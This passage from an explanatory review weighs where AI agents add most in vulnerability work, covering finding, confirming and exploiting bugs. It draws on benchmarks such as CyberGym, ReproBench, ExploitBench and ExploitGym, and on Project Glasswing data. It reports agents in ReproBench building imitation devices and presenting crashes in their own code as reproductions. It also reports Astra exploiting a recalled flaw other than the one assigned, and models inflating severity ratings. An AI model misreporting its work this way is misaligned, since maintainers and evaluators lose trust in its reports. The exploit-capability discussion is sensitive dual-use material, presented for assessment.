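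In an easier version, the agent received the crash report and an input that triggered the flaw, and only had to write the patch. The researchers first tested four models on 615 of the flaws, then three newer models on all 920.

| Model | Flaws in test | Caused a confirmed crash | Also wrote a working patch | Patch also fixed the recorded flaw | Patch-only version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 615 | 18.1% | 10.6% | 3.4% | 77.4% |
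| Claude Opus 4.5 | 615 | 24.9% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 615 | 29.6% | 22.6% | 5.0% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 615 | 30.2% | 20.7% | 6.5% | 58.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 920 | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 920 | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 920 | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% | 87.1% |

(Sonnet 4.5 and the two Opus models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold. Opus 4.6 reached 66.3 percent on the crash test when the researchers removed its spending limit.)

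Opus 4.5 patched 82.3 percent of the flaws when it had a crash to start from, but completed the whole task only 19.2 percent of the time. Shi and colleagues conclude from this gap that "vulnerability discovery, rather than patch generation, is the primary bottleneck". The newer results fit that reading in one respect. The chance of completing the whole task is the chance of causing a crash, multiplied by the chance of writing a working patch after a crash. For GPT-5.4, this gives:

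0.659 ≈ 0.679 × 0.97

Once GPT-5.4 had a crash, it nearly always produced a working patch, and almost all of its failures came earlier. Those earlier failures cover two stages, because an agent had to both notice a flaw and build an input that triggered it to count as having found it. Shi and colleagues examined 200 attempts by Opus 4.5. In some, the agent located the right part of the code but could not trace the path from the input to the flaw, so it made progress on static bug finding but failed at dynamic triage. In others, the agent gave up after a few wrong guesses or lacked specialist knowledge of subjects such as cryptography.

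A more basic problem with using the result to support the first position is that a bottleneck is the stage where agents do worst, while the position is about where they add most to older tools. All 920 flaws came from the records of OSS-Fuzz, so none of them can show that agents find flaws that fuzzers miss. The benchmark also relies on sanitizers for its automatic check, so it covers only memory errors in C and C++ and leaves out logic errors, where agents should have the greatest advantage over fuzzers.

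Only about a third of GPT-5.4's working patches also fixed the recorded flaw, so the model had often triggered a different flaw, or the same underlying mistake in a different way. Some of the different flaws may have been ones that fuzzers had missed, but the scores don't distinguish them from the rest.

Memorization is a limited concern here, even though the flaws are historical. With the $10 limit, Opus 4.5 completed 19.4 percent of tasks whose flaws were public before its training data ended, and 18.8 percent of tasks whose flaws were disclosed later.

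Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEC-bench Pro*, make a different criticism of benchmarks built on fuzzing harnesses. A harness directs the agent to one narrow entry point into the program, so the agent can sometimes succeed by altering input bytes without auditing much code. A security researcher new to a large project has to find a suitable entry point as well as the bug.

### Project Glasswing and the spending behind it

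Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, giving selected companies and open-source groups access to Claude Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws. Anthropic reported that many of the flaws the model found were 10 or 20 years old, and that the oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Such an old flaw in a carefully reviewed system suggests that people and fuzzers had both missed it many times.

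Published vulnerabilities rose over the same period. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organizations published 142 percent more high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262 percent more in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks, one of the participants, said that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model had not discovered any new classes of flaw.

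The main objection to this evidence is Epoch AI's point about spending: Anthropic had offered Glasswing participants up to $100 million in credits for using its models. The number of flaws found depends on two things:

flaws found = money spent × flaws found per dollar

If the organizations spent 3.6 times as much on searching in May as before, the whole increase could have happened without any improvement in the model. But searchers usually find the easy flaws first, so additional spending tends to turn up fewer flaws per dollar. If the yield per dollar stayed constant at much higher spending, the model might have improved. Publication counts alone can't show whether it did, particularly because many entries appear well after the discovery.

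The spending objection is strong against the claim that Mythos Preview was a leap in bug finding, but much weaker against the first position. If older models could have found the same flaws for the same money, then agents were already excellent bug finders before April 2026, as AISLE's OpenSSL results suggest. Undermining the first position would take evidence that fuzzers or human experts with the same budget would have found as many flaws, and the Glasswing figures don't include that comparison. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview probably stands out more for raising fewer false alarms and ranking flaws better.

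### Small models and a well-audited program

AISLE tested whether finding these flaws required a frontier model. It isolated the relevant code from some of Anthropic's showcase examples and gave it to small models that anyone can download. All eight models detected a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, according to AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. The smallest had 3.6 billion active parameters (the numbers a model uses to process each piece of text) and cost $0.11 per million tokens. Another small model identified the core of the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. AISLE sells a competing system, so it has an interest in showing that customers don't need Mythos.

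Critics replied that isolating the code removes most of the work. The models also received a description of the vulnerability to look for and hints about the type of bug, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*. One commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* likened the test to "distinguishing a needle from a single straw", and counted 18 correct detections in 18 cases but also 12 false alarms in 18. At that rate, a search through 3,000 harmless functions would produce 2,000 false alarms.

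AISLE answered its critics with a second experiment, in which small models scanned an entire codebase without being told where to look. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the models detected the FreeBSD flaw again in repeated tests, and that the work also uncovered new FreeBSD bugs, which the maintainers confirmed. This answers the critics better than the first test did, but it needs a count of false alarms to be fully convincing. Fort adds in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that a tracking project at UC Berkeley ranks AISLE first in three of its eight categories of zero-day discovery. That ranking reflects AISLE's whole system, so it doesn't show how much of the work a small model could do.

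On harder targets, the choice of model mattered a lot. SEC-bench Pro contains 344 flaws from two browser engines and the Linux kernel. GPT-5.5 solved 58 percent of them, while GLM-5, a model with downloadable weights, solved about 4 percent (13 flaws). Lee and colleagues gave the agents instructions for triggering each flaw, so the benchmark mostly tests whether an agent can reproduce a known flaw. A cheap model may therefore recognize suspicious code but be unable to prove it is dangerous.

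Results from curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, point in the other direction. curl is among the most heavily fuzzed and audited programs written in C, and its maintainers had already used several AI tools on it. According to heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*, a third party ran Mythos Preview on curl's source code for the project after problems with access. The scan covered 178,000 lines and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which the maintainers accepted one, of low severity. According to Random Chaos' *Curl's Daniel Stenberg*, three of the others were false alarms and the fourth was an ordinary bug, but Epoch AI counts all four as false alarms.

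Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, concluded in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the excitement about Mythos Preview had been "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools. He also acknowledged that earlier AI tools had easier bugs to find, because each round of repairs leaves fewer and harder ones. The curl result is therefore evidence against a large gap between Mythos Preview and its predecessors, but not against AI bug finding in general, since the earlier AI tools had led to more fixes than Mythos did.

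### Results from autumn 2026

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that by November 2026, curl had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic because they did not describe vulnerabilities. The rejected reports were a heavy burden for the maintainers, but if even a few of the other 15 were genuine, curl contained more flaws than the one the May scan had suggested.

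The number of published vulnerabilities also kept growing. It passed 100,000 for the year on November 13, more than double the total for 2025, according to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026). Microsoft alone fixed a record 622 flaws in one monthly update in July. These totals include flaws that people found without AI, so they don't directly measure how much agents contributed. VulnCheck could attribute only 442 published entries to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of the year's total.

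That small share probably understates what Glasswing achieved. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can measure only the flaws Anthropic reports to open-source projects. Flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products don't appear in Anthropic's public record. The 442 entries also leave out any flaws people found with other companies' models.

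Some evidence suggests that AI finds serious bugs as well as trivial ones. Google's analysis found that AI-discovered vulnerabilities were more likely than others to let an attacker run code on a machine over a network (remote code execution), according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google*. The difference might partly reflect where people point their agents, since a company paying for a search will often start with its most exposed software.

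The clearest example of AI helping a beginner comes from *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026). Otto, a journalist with no coding experience, describes finding a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin used by more than 40,000 sites. The work took six hours and two free AI models. One success doesn't show how often other beginners would succeed, but someone who couldn't code would have had little chance of finding the flaw without the models.

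## The case that agents add most to confirming and ranking bugs

Someone has to check each suspected flaw, and supporters of the second position argue that proving a flaw was always harder than suspecting one. Static analysers had long produced more warnings than people could investigate, and chatbots then made it easy to write convincing reports of bugs that weren't real. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describes one sent to curl that named a function that did not exist and included an invented crash. After receiving many such reports, curl stopped paying rewards for bug reports on February 1, 2026.

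On this view, the important change is that agents can now test the bugs they suspect and drop those that fail. The photo viewer's maintainer then receives a file that crashes the parser, instead of a written claim that one could exist.

Small improvements in this filtering matter a lot when false suspicions far outnumber real ones. Let r be the share of suspicions that are real, t the share of real flaws that an agent confirms, and f the share of false suspicions that it wrongly confirms. The share of its reports that are real, known as precision, is then:

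precision = rt / (rt + (1 − r)f)

Suppose an agent checks 1,000 suspected flaws, 10 of which are real, and confirms nine of the real ones. If it also confirms 5 percent of the false ones, its user gets about 59 reports, and only 15 percent of them are real. If it confirms just 0.5 percent of the false ones, the user gets the same nine real flaws in about 14 reports, which is three quarters less to read, and 65 percent of the reports are real.

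The same agent will look worse on well-audited code. If only one suspicion in 1,000 is real, the better agent's precision falls back to 15 percent.

### What someone has to decide

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, lists questions that maintainers have to answer about each finding, including whether it is a vulnerability or an ordinary bug, whether anyone can reach the faulty component, and whether somebody has already found it. An oracle can answer some of these much better than others.

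| Decision | What an automatic check can show | What still needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Is it real? | An input makes the program fail with a specific memory error | Whether the test set-up was realistic; most flaws that cause no memory error |
| Is it new? | Two crashes look alike, or the same patch stops both | Whether crashes that look different have the same cause |
| Can an attacker reach it? | An input gets from one entry point to the faulty code | Whether real installations expose that entry point to strangers, and whether the project promises to protect it |
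| How severe is it? | The type of error | What an attacker would gain, and how urgently users need a fix |

Fuzzers had largely automated the first decision for their own findings. Agents add more when a suspected bug comes from reading code or from a written report, which an ordinary fuzzer can't use.

### CyberGym

That step from a written claim to a crash is the main task in *CyberGym*, a benchmark by Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025). It contains 1,507 historical flaws from 188 projects, all from OSS-Fuzz records. The agent gets the pre-fix code, a working build and a description of the flaw. The median description is 24 words long, and the median project has about 387,000 lines of code. The agent writes an input, sees how the program responds and tries again.

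An attempt succeeds if the input causes a sanitizer crash in the version before the patch but not in the version after it. The second condition is meant to link the crash to the flaw that the patch fixes.

Reproducing a known flaw from a public report is slow work for people. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that experts need about five hours, and much longer if the report has no usable proof of concept.

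The first agents failed most of the time. Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 did best, reproducing 17.9 percent of the flaws. On a sample of 300 tasks, GPT-5's success rate rose from 7.7 to 22.0 percent when it could reason at length. Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 did much worse on flaws that needed long inputs. Even so, a full run cost only about $3,000, or about $11 for each flaw reproduced at Sonnet 4's success rate.

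The description helped considerably. GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9 percent of the flaws with it and 3.5 percent without it.

By 2026, the benchmark had become so easy that it no longer separated the best models. Epoch AI lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 74 percent and considers the benchmark essentially saturated. Epoch judged about 5 percent of the descriptions too vague to identify the flaw, so it treats 95 percent as the maximum score. It suspects the true maximum is lower still, because the instructions don't make clear that the agent must trigger the described flaw and no other. According to Anthropic's figures, frontier models succeed more than 95 percent of the time when any crash counts.

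This rapid improvement is the best controlled evidence for the second position, but it covers only half of the filtering problem. Every description in CyberGym refers to a real flaw, so an agent never has to reject a false claim, and the benchmark measures t in the formula above but not f.

Much sorting can remain after an agent causes a crash. In the first tests, the agents produced 759 inputs that also crashed the patched programs, so these inputs had probably triggered something other than the intended flaw. Thirty-five of them still crashed the latest versions. Wang and colleagues analysed those 35 by hand and found nine previously unreported flaws, which had been in the code for an average of at least 969 days. In a separate open-ended search of 431 projects, GPT-5 caused 56 crashes, which the researchers traced by hand to 22 unreported flaws.

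### When the oracle is wrong

SEC-bench Pro, the benchmark of browser-engine and Linux kernel flaws, gives agents less information. They learn which parts of the source code to examine, which type of flaw to look for and what error to produce, but not where the mistake is. They have 90 minutes and may not use a fuzzer.

GPT-5.5 scored 58 percent overall, but its results varied widely by target. It solved 77 percent of the Linux tasks, 48 percent of those for V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine) and 44 percent of those for SpiderMonkey (Firefox's). Lee and colleagues explain that a program can reach a kernel flaw through explicit system calls, whereas a browser flaw may appear only after the engine has optimized a script in a particular way. The time limit also affected results. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 39 percent of the Linux tasks, but 91 percent of those it finished in time, although these may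 have been the easier ones.

The researchers also compared ways of grading the attempts and found that counting every crash as a success inflated the scores. GPT-5.5 solved 58 of the V8 tasks by that rule, but it had not triggered the right flaw in nine of them. Excluding such cases lowered Opus 4.6's count from 42 to 23.

A stricter rule like CyberGym's made the opposite mistake, rejecting 204 of 464 valid successes across all the models. Sometimes the official patch left a related crash in place, and sometimes the patched program stopped with a harmless error that the rule counted as a failure. The rule affected the strongest agents most, rejecting 56 of GPT-5.5's 106 successes on Linux.

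Lee and colleagues got much better results by having a language model read the evidence from the vulnerable, patched and latest versions. About 99 percent of the successes it accepted were genuine, and it recognized 97 percent of the genuine ones. A model can therefore usually identify which flaw caused a crash, something simple rules often get wrong. But the model was told which flaw to expect, and a maintainer with a new report doesn't have that information.

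### ReproBench

In both benchmarks, people had already built the program and got it running. *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) left that work to the agents. It used 30 flaws in firmware, the built-in software of devices such as routers and cameras. For each flaw, the agent was given only the CVE identifier, the flaw's number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The agent had to find and unpack the right firmware, identify the faulty program, get it running outside its original device, and then trigger the flaw.

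Five models tried each flaw three times, for 450 runs in total. They triggered the flaw in the real firmware for only eight of the 150 flaw-model pairs, or 5.3 percent. Agents averaged 13.9 out of 15 points for gathering information, but 3.7 out of 20 for getting the program to run.

The agents' behavior when they got stuck is a bigger problem for the second position. In 45.3 percent of runs, they built an imitation of the vulnerable device and demonstrated the flaw on that. Many of these runs produced coherent reports and real crash signals, but the crash was in a program that the agent had just written. In one case, the firmware was publicly available, but agents checked for it in only one of 15 runs. In the other 14, they assumed they couldn't get it and built an imitation.

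An oracle that checked only for a crash would have accepted some of these imitations. He and colleagues required evidence from the real firmware, so they gave the imitations no credit for the last two steps. Stronger models were not reliably more careful. GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, accounted for five of the eight successes, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one each.

Firmware is an unusually hard case, and 30 flaws is a small sample. Maintainers who check reports about their own software already have a working build, so the low success rate applies more to outsiders. The false confirmations matter to maintainers too, since anyone can send them a report in which the supposed reproduction never ran their code.

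### False alarms in practice

Epoch AI concluded, largely from reports by organizations that used Mythos Preview, that the model's advantage in finding flaws lies mainly in fewer false alarms and better ranking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems and that its team considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than 10 times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Most of these were probably real, since Mozilla fixed them, but the figure doesn't show how many other findings Mozilla discarded.

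Epoch AI also counts curl among the projects that saw few false alarms, although curl's security team spent hours reviewing the scan's five "confirmed" findings and reduced them to one. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg called the label "a little amusing" because only the AI had confirmed the findings.

Anthropic asks six outside security firms to reproduce its models' findings in open-source software and judge their severity. According to Anthropic (2026), the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings as of November 2 and judged 6,009 of them (94.2 percent) real. That share is far higher than it was for early chatbot reports.

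According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), however, the findings counted as "real" include duplicates and bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix, perhaps because an attacker cannot reach the faulty code. The firms also prioritize findings that look serious, so the rate may not apply to the rest.

Maintainers apply a narrower test, and the results at curl were very different. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, an opt-in service that leaves more of the checking to the projects. VulnCheck found that by November curl had rejected 19 of the service's reports, accepted six as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet assessed nine. Curl had therefore accepted 24 percent of the reports it had assessed. Part of the gap between 24 and 94 percent is probably due to curl having few flaws left to find. The rest may be because not every bug is a vulnerability. Stenberg wrote in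 October that AI was "great at finding bugs" but "still weak at understanding security context".

Agents were also weak at recognizing duplicates. An agent that can prove a crash is real may still fail to notice that its own team has already reported the bug. VulnCheck counted more than 1,650 duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger of findings. Anthropic applies that label when a finding turns out to be the same bug as another of its own, which suggests that the duplicates came from repeated findings within Anthropic, though VulnCheck took them as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. Many of these duplicates had already gone to maintainers, and Anthropic lowered its totals in November to remove them.

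### Ranking by severity

The models were much less reliable at rating severity than at judging whether a bug was real. In May, Anthropic reported on 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers found that 90.6 percent were real, but only 62.4 percent were high or critical. Nearly a third of the real bugs were therefore less serious than the model had rated them.

Maintainers were even stricter. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. These flaws aren't a random sample, because maintainers have rated only some of the flaws. Garrity also suggests that Claude might have done better with instructions from an expert in severity. Still, maintainers can't use a ranking to decide what to fix first if it puts about nine out of 10 flaws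 near the top.

This doesn't contradict Epoch AI's view that Mythos Preview ranks flaws better than its predecessors, since a model can improve and still exaggerate.

People have no agreed method for ranking flaws either. *FORGE* (Shaikh, 2026) reviews research on three common systems. CVSS scores a flaw by its characteristics, EPSS estimates the chance that someone will exploit it within 30 days, and SSVC sorts flaws by what a particular organization should do about them. The three often disagree about the same flaw. In one evaluation the paper cites, language models' SSVC judgments were consistently too high and agreed poorly with those of experts. Without an accepted answer, nobody can build an oracle for severity as reliable as a sanitizer is for memory errors.

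### The work left for maintainers

Anthropic's figures show how many findings remain at each step. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the counts of reports and patches for May, and Anthropic published the November counts.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
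| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

By November, the outside firms had reviewed only about 17 percent of the suspected flaws, and Anthropic describes human triage and review as the "rate limiting step". This supports the claim that triage is the bottleneck, but counts against the claim that agents have removed it. If agents could triage reliably alone, Anthropic would have little need for six outside firms. One could reply that the firms confirm about 17 of every 18 findings they review, so much of their work may be unnecessary. Anthropic has already sent maintainers 3,225 findings without an independent check, some of them at the maintainers' request.

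Early on, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called it "weird" that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic would not release details. In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low patch count: most reports were still within the usual 90 days for a fix, some projects patched flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded.

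The first reason no longer explains much. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by May, about 60 percent of those flaws would still have been unpatched more than five months later. Duplicates in the May total might account for some of the gap between reports and patches. The true number of patches is also uncertain. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives VulnCheck's figure of 217, which comes from Anthropic's ledger instead of its dashboard. Garrity found a similar mismatch in September, when the ledger listed 202 fixes and the dashboard listed 421.

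Maintainer overload is easier to document. Anthropic reported that some maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches, and that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. A Linux Foundation survey found that low-quality AI output hits large open-source projects hardest and that their maintainers now rank burnout as their top concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*).

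Better reports have not necessarily meant less work. Stenberg writes that curl now gets few worthless reports but many good ones, and that several people often send the same one because they run the same tools. Each report takes hours or days to assess, and the better ones take longer because nobody can dismiss them at a glance. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, the fix is usually quick. Most of the human effort at curl therefore still goes into assessing reports, the stage that agents have changed most according to the second position.

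Some companies have started to take on more of that effort. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it planned to move its support gradually from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them. GitHub and Microsoft went further in a pilot described in Wolf and Cochran's (2026) *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. The two companies started with thousands of raw AI findings about six open-source projects and sent the maintainers 99 checked reports.

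## The case that agents add most to writing exploits

The photo viewer's crash file only makes the parser write to the wrong place in memory. To turn it into an exploit, someone has to understand exactly how the running viewer arranges its memory and then get past each built-in defence. Fuzzers help little with this, because a random change to a crash file usually just produces another crash.

Supporters of the third position argue first that older tools achieved little at this stage. AEG and Mayhem could exploit a few kinds of flaw in small programs but could not handle browsers. Agents that exploit browser flaws are therefore doing something earlier tools could barely do, whereas agents that find bugs have to improve on fuzzers, which found more than half of the planted flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge.

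The other argument is how quickly models improved in 2026. Cheng and colleagues, who test Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, write that the strongest models of February could barely produce exploits in simulated tests with most defences turned off. In April, Mythos Preview could produce complete exploits for some of the world's most widely used software. The researchers worried more about its ability to turn flaws into partial gains and combine those gains into a full attack than about its ability to find bugs. They expected models this capable to become widely available within 6 to 12 months, after which writing exploits would take much less specialist knowledge.

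Two benchmarks that appeared in spring 2026 made it possible to test these claims.

### ExploitBench

Lee and Brumley built ExploitBench from 41 patched flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. V8 is a difficult target. Its defences include its own sandbox, meant to confine a successful attack to a limited area of memory. The benchmark leaves V8's normal defences on. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws, even after the patch is public.

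The agent receives the vulnerable source code, the patch that fixed it and a short description of the flaw, but no input that triggers the flaw. An attacker who studies a new patch before users have installed it is in much the same position. Each attempt lasts up to 300 turns, each a round of reasoning followed by one action.

The benchmark's five tiers are reaching the faulty code, triggering the flaw, gaining some control of memory inside the V8 sandbox, getting access to memory outside it and taking full control. Automatic checks grade all 16 capabilities using random values that change between rounds, so an agent can't pass by copying a memory address from an earlier run or a published exploit. Agents submitted 429 attempts with such fixed addresses, and none earned any credit.

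The table shows how many of the 41 flaws each model took to a given tier in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the flaw | Some control inside the sandbox | Access outside the sandbox | Ran its own code | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
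| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | $35 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1 |

The first column means little, since the patch shows where the faulty code is. The public models differed a good deal in how often they triggered the flaw, but the V8 sandbox stopped nearly all of them. GPT-5.5 got past it on two flaws, and ran its own code on one flaw when Lee and Brumley repeated the test with OpenAI's scaffold. Mythos Preview did so on 18 flaws, or 21 counting a second set of runs in which the test software prompted the model to keep going.

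The sandbox was also the hardest step for Mythos Preview. It escaped on 21 (60 percent) of the 35 flaws where it had gained some control inside, and then ran its own code on 18 of those 21. Lee and Brumley's statement that the model met no barrier refers to the 21 flaws where it had already escaped.

The weaker models' success depended heavily on the type of flaw. They did best on flaws in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a compact code format for browsers, where the relevant code is small and fairly self-contained. They gained no control from flaws in the compiler that optimizes scripts as they run, because exploiting them requires reasoning about many processing steps and their timing. Mythos Preview exploited both kinds of flaw.

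The public exploits for one flaw worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time, using an approach that Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit had discussed and dismissed as too complex.

The costs suggest how much this could save. Three attempts at each of the 41 flaws, at $204 per attempt, cost about $25,000 in total, or roughly $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws that Mythos Preview exploited. That is about a seventh of Google's reward, though the two amounts aren't strictly comparable, because Google requires an exploit for the version of V8 in current use and pays only the first person to submit one.

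### A perfect score and a newer set of flaws

By September 2026, ExploitBench could no longer distinguish between the best models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new model scored 100 percent, even at the lowest reasoning effort the company tested.

OpenAI gave Astra five attempts at each flaw and averaged the results over all 41:

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₄₁) / 41

Here, s is 1 if the agent got its own code to run in any of the five attempts. Otherwise, s is the number of distinct capabilities it showed across the five attempts, divided by 16. Running its own code is one of the 16, so a perfect score means that Astra got its code to run at least once for every flaw.

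Counting every attempt gives a less dramatic picture. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, that model wrote full exploits in 222 of 410 runs, or 54 percent. Half of those runs included prompts to keep trying. If every run had the same 54 percent chance of success and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one success in five would be:

1 − 0.46⁵ ≈ 0.98

In practice, successes tend to cluster on the easier flaws, so the true figure is probably lower. But the scoring rule could still account for much of the gap between 54 and 100 percent.

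OpenAI warned that memorization may have inflated Astra's score, since the flaws had been public for some time. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw in the same old version of V8 and used that one to run its code. The benchmark's random values don't prevent this, because the agent did write a working exploit, even though it didn't need the patch it had been given.

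The company therefore built a second test, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes as a set of 20 high-severity V8 flaws from June to August 2026. The system card adds that all of them became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0 percent, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI reports that Astra ran its own code far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far less text.

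The drop from 100 to 39 percent doesn't show how much Astra had memorized. OpenAI discusses the newer test in terms of how often the agent ran its own code, which is a stricter measure than a score that gives partial credit. The newer flaws may also be harder. Epoch AI notes that the original 41 were all known or strongly suspected to allow code execution, and some of the 20 newer ones may not allow it. Even so, Astra's 39 percent on flaws it could not have read about is close to Mythos Preview's result in May on the older ones (18 of 41, or 44 percent, with three attempts at each).

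During this test, Astra also found two zero-days in V8 and used them in its exploits. It can't have learned about those from published accounts.

### ExploitGym

ExploitGym, by Wang and colleagues, is much broader than ExploitBench, which covers a single program. Its original version contains 898 flaws: 520 in ordinary programs from 161 open-source projects, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it (in the photo viewer's case, the crash file), but not the patch. It then has two hours and one attempt to exploit a separate copy of the program.

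To show that it has gained control, the agent must retrieve a secret that it could read only by running code with forbidden privileges. A second AI agent then checks whether the exploit used the assigned flaw. Wang and colleagues compared two of these checking agents with human experts on 58 exploits, and one agreed with the experts on all 58 and the other on 56.

In the main test, the researchers turned off standard defences such as memory randomization. They then turned the defences back on and retested each model only on the tasks it had solved.

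| Model | Solved | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Solved again with defences on | Secrets captured through any flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 | 45 | 226 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 21 | 210 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 3 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
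| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

(The researchers ran these tests with the companies' safety filters off.)

Mythos Preview solved 17.5 percent of the tasks, which somewhat understates its ability because some tasks were impossible to solve. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that they thought 60 to 70 percent of the flaws would allow code execution with the defences off. If the figure is 65 percent, Mythos Preview exploited about 27 percent of the exploitable flaws.

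Better models were also cheaper per exploit, even when each attempt cost more. GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task, or about $260 per working exploit including the failures, compared with about $1,300 for Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues don't give a cost for Mythos Preview.

Some low scores may reflect a lack of persistence more than a lack of skill. Opus 4.7 scored below the older Opus 4.6 and spent an average of only 14 minutes on each task, because it often decided early that the flaw was not exploitable. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this too. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds. Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after half an hour, but Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks after two hours.

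The models differed most on the Linux kernel tasks. Many programs share the kernel's memory at once, which makes the layout hard to predict, and many kernel flaws depend on timing that an attacker can't fully control. GPT-5.5 solved 22 kernel tasks and Mythos Preview solved 12, while no other model solved more than one. Wang and colleagues consider success on these tasks the strongest sign of advanced ability, and GPT-5.5 led on them although it trailed overall.

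Comparisons between the companies' models need some caution. Anthropic ran the tests of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 itself and used another Claude model as the judge. Only that judge's verdicts differed from the human experts', in two cases where it wrongly accepted an exploit for an unrelated flaw. Cheng and colleagues write that all models received identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions. These problems don't come close to explaining the difference between 15 and 157 successes for the two models Anthropic ran, but they could matter more for the difference between 157 and 120.

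### Captures through other flaws

Agents often captured the secret without using the flaw they had been assigned. Mythos Preview did so in 69 of its 226 captures and GPT-5.5 in 90 of its 210. In most of the cases Wang and colleagues inspected, the agent noticed a more useful flaw nearby while studying the assigned one. More rarely, it concluded that the assigned flaw was a dead end and searched the program for others, in a few cases by running a fuzzer.

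Wang and colleagues don't count these as successes because they want to compare agents on the same flaws, but an attacker would have no reason to make that distinction. If any route counts, Mythos Preview gained control of a quarter of the targets and GPT-5.5 almost as many.

It's less clear which position these results support. The agents had to find the other flaws before they could exploit them, so the captures are also evidence for bug finding. Some captures may have required little of either skill, because the programs were old versions and the agents could have remembered flaws published since their release.

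### Scores since May

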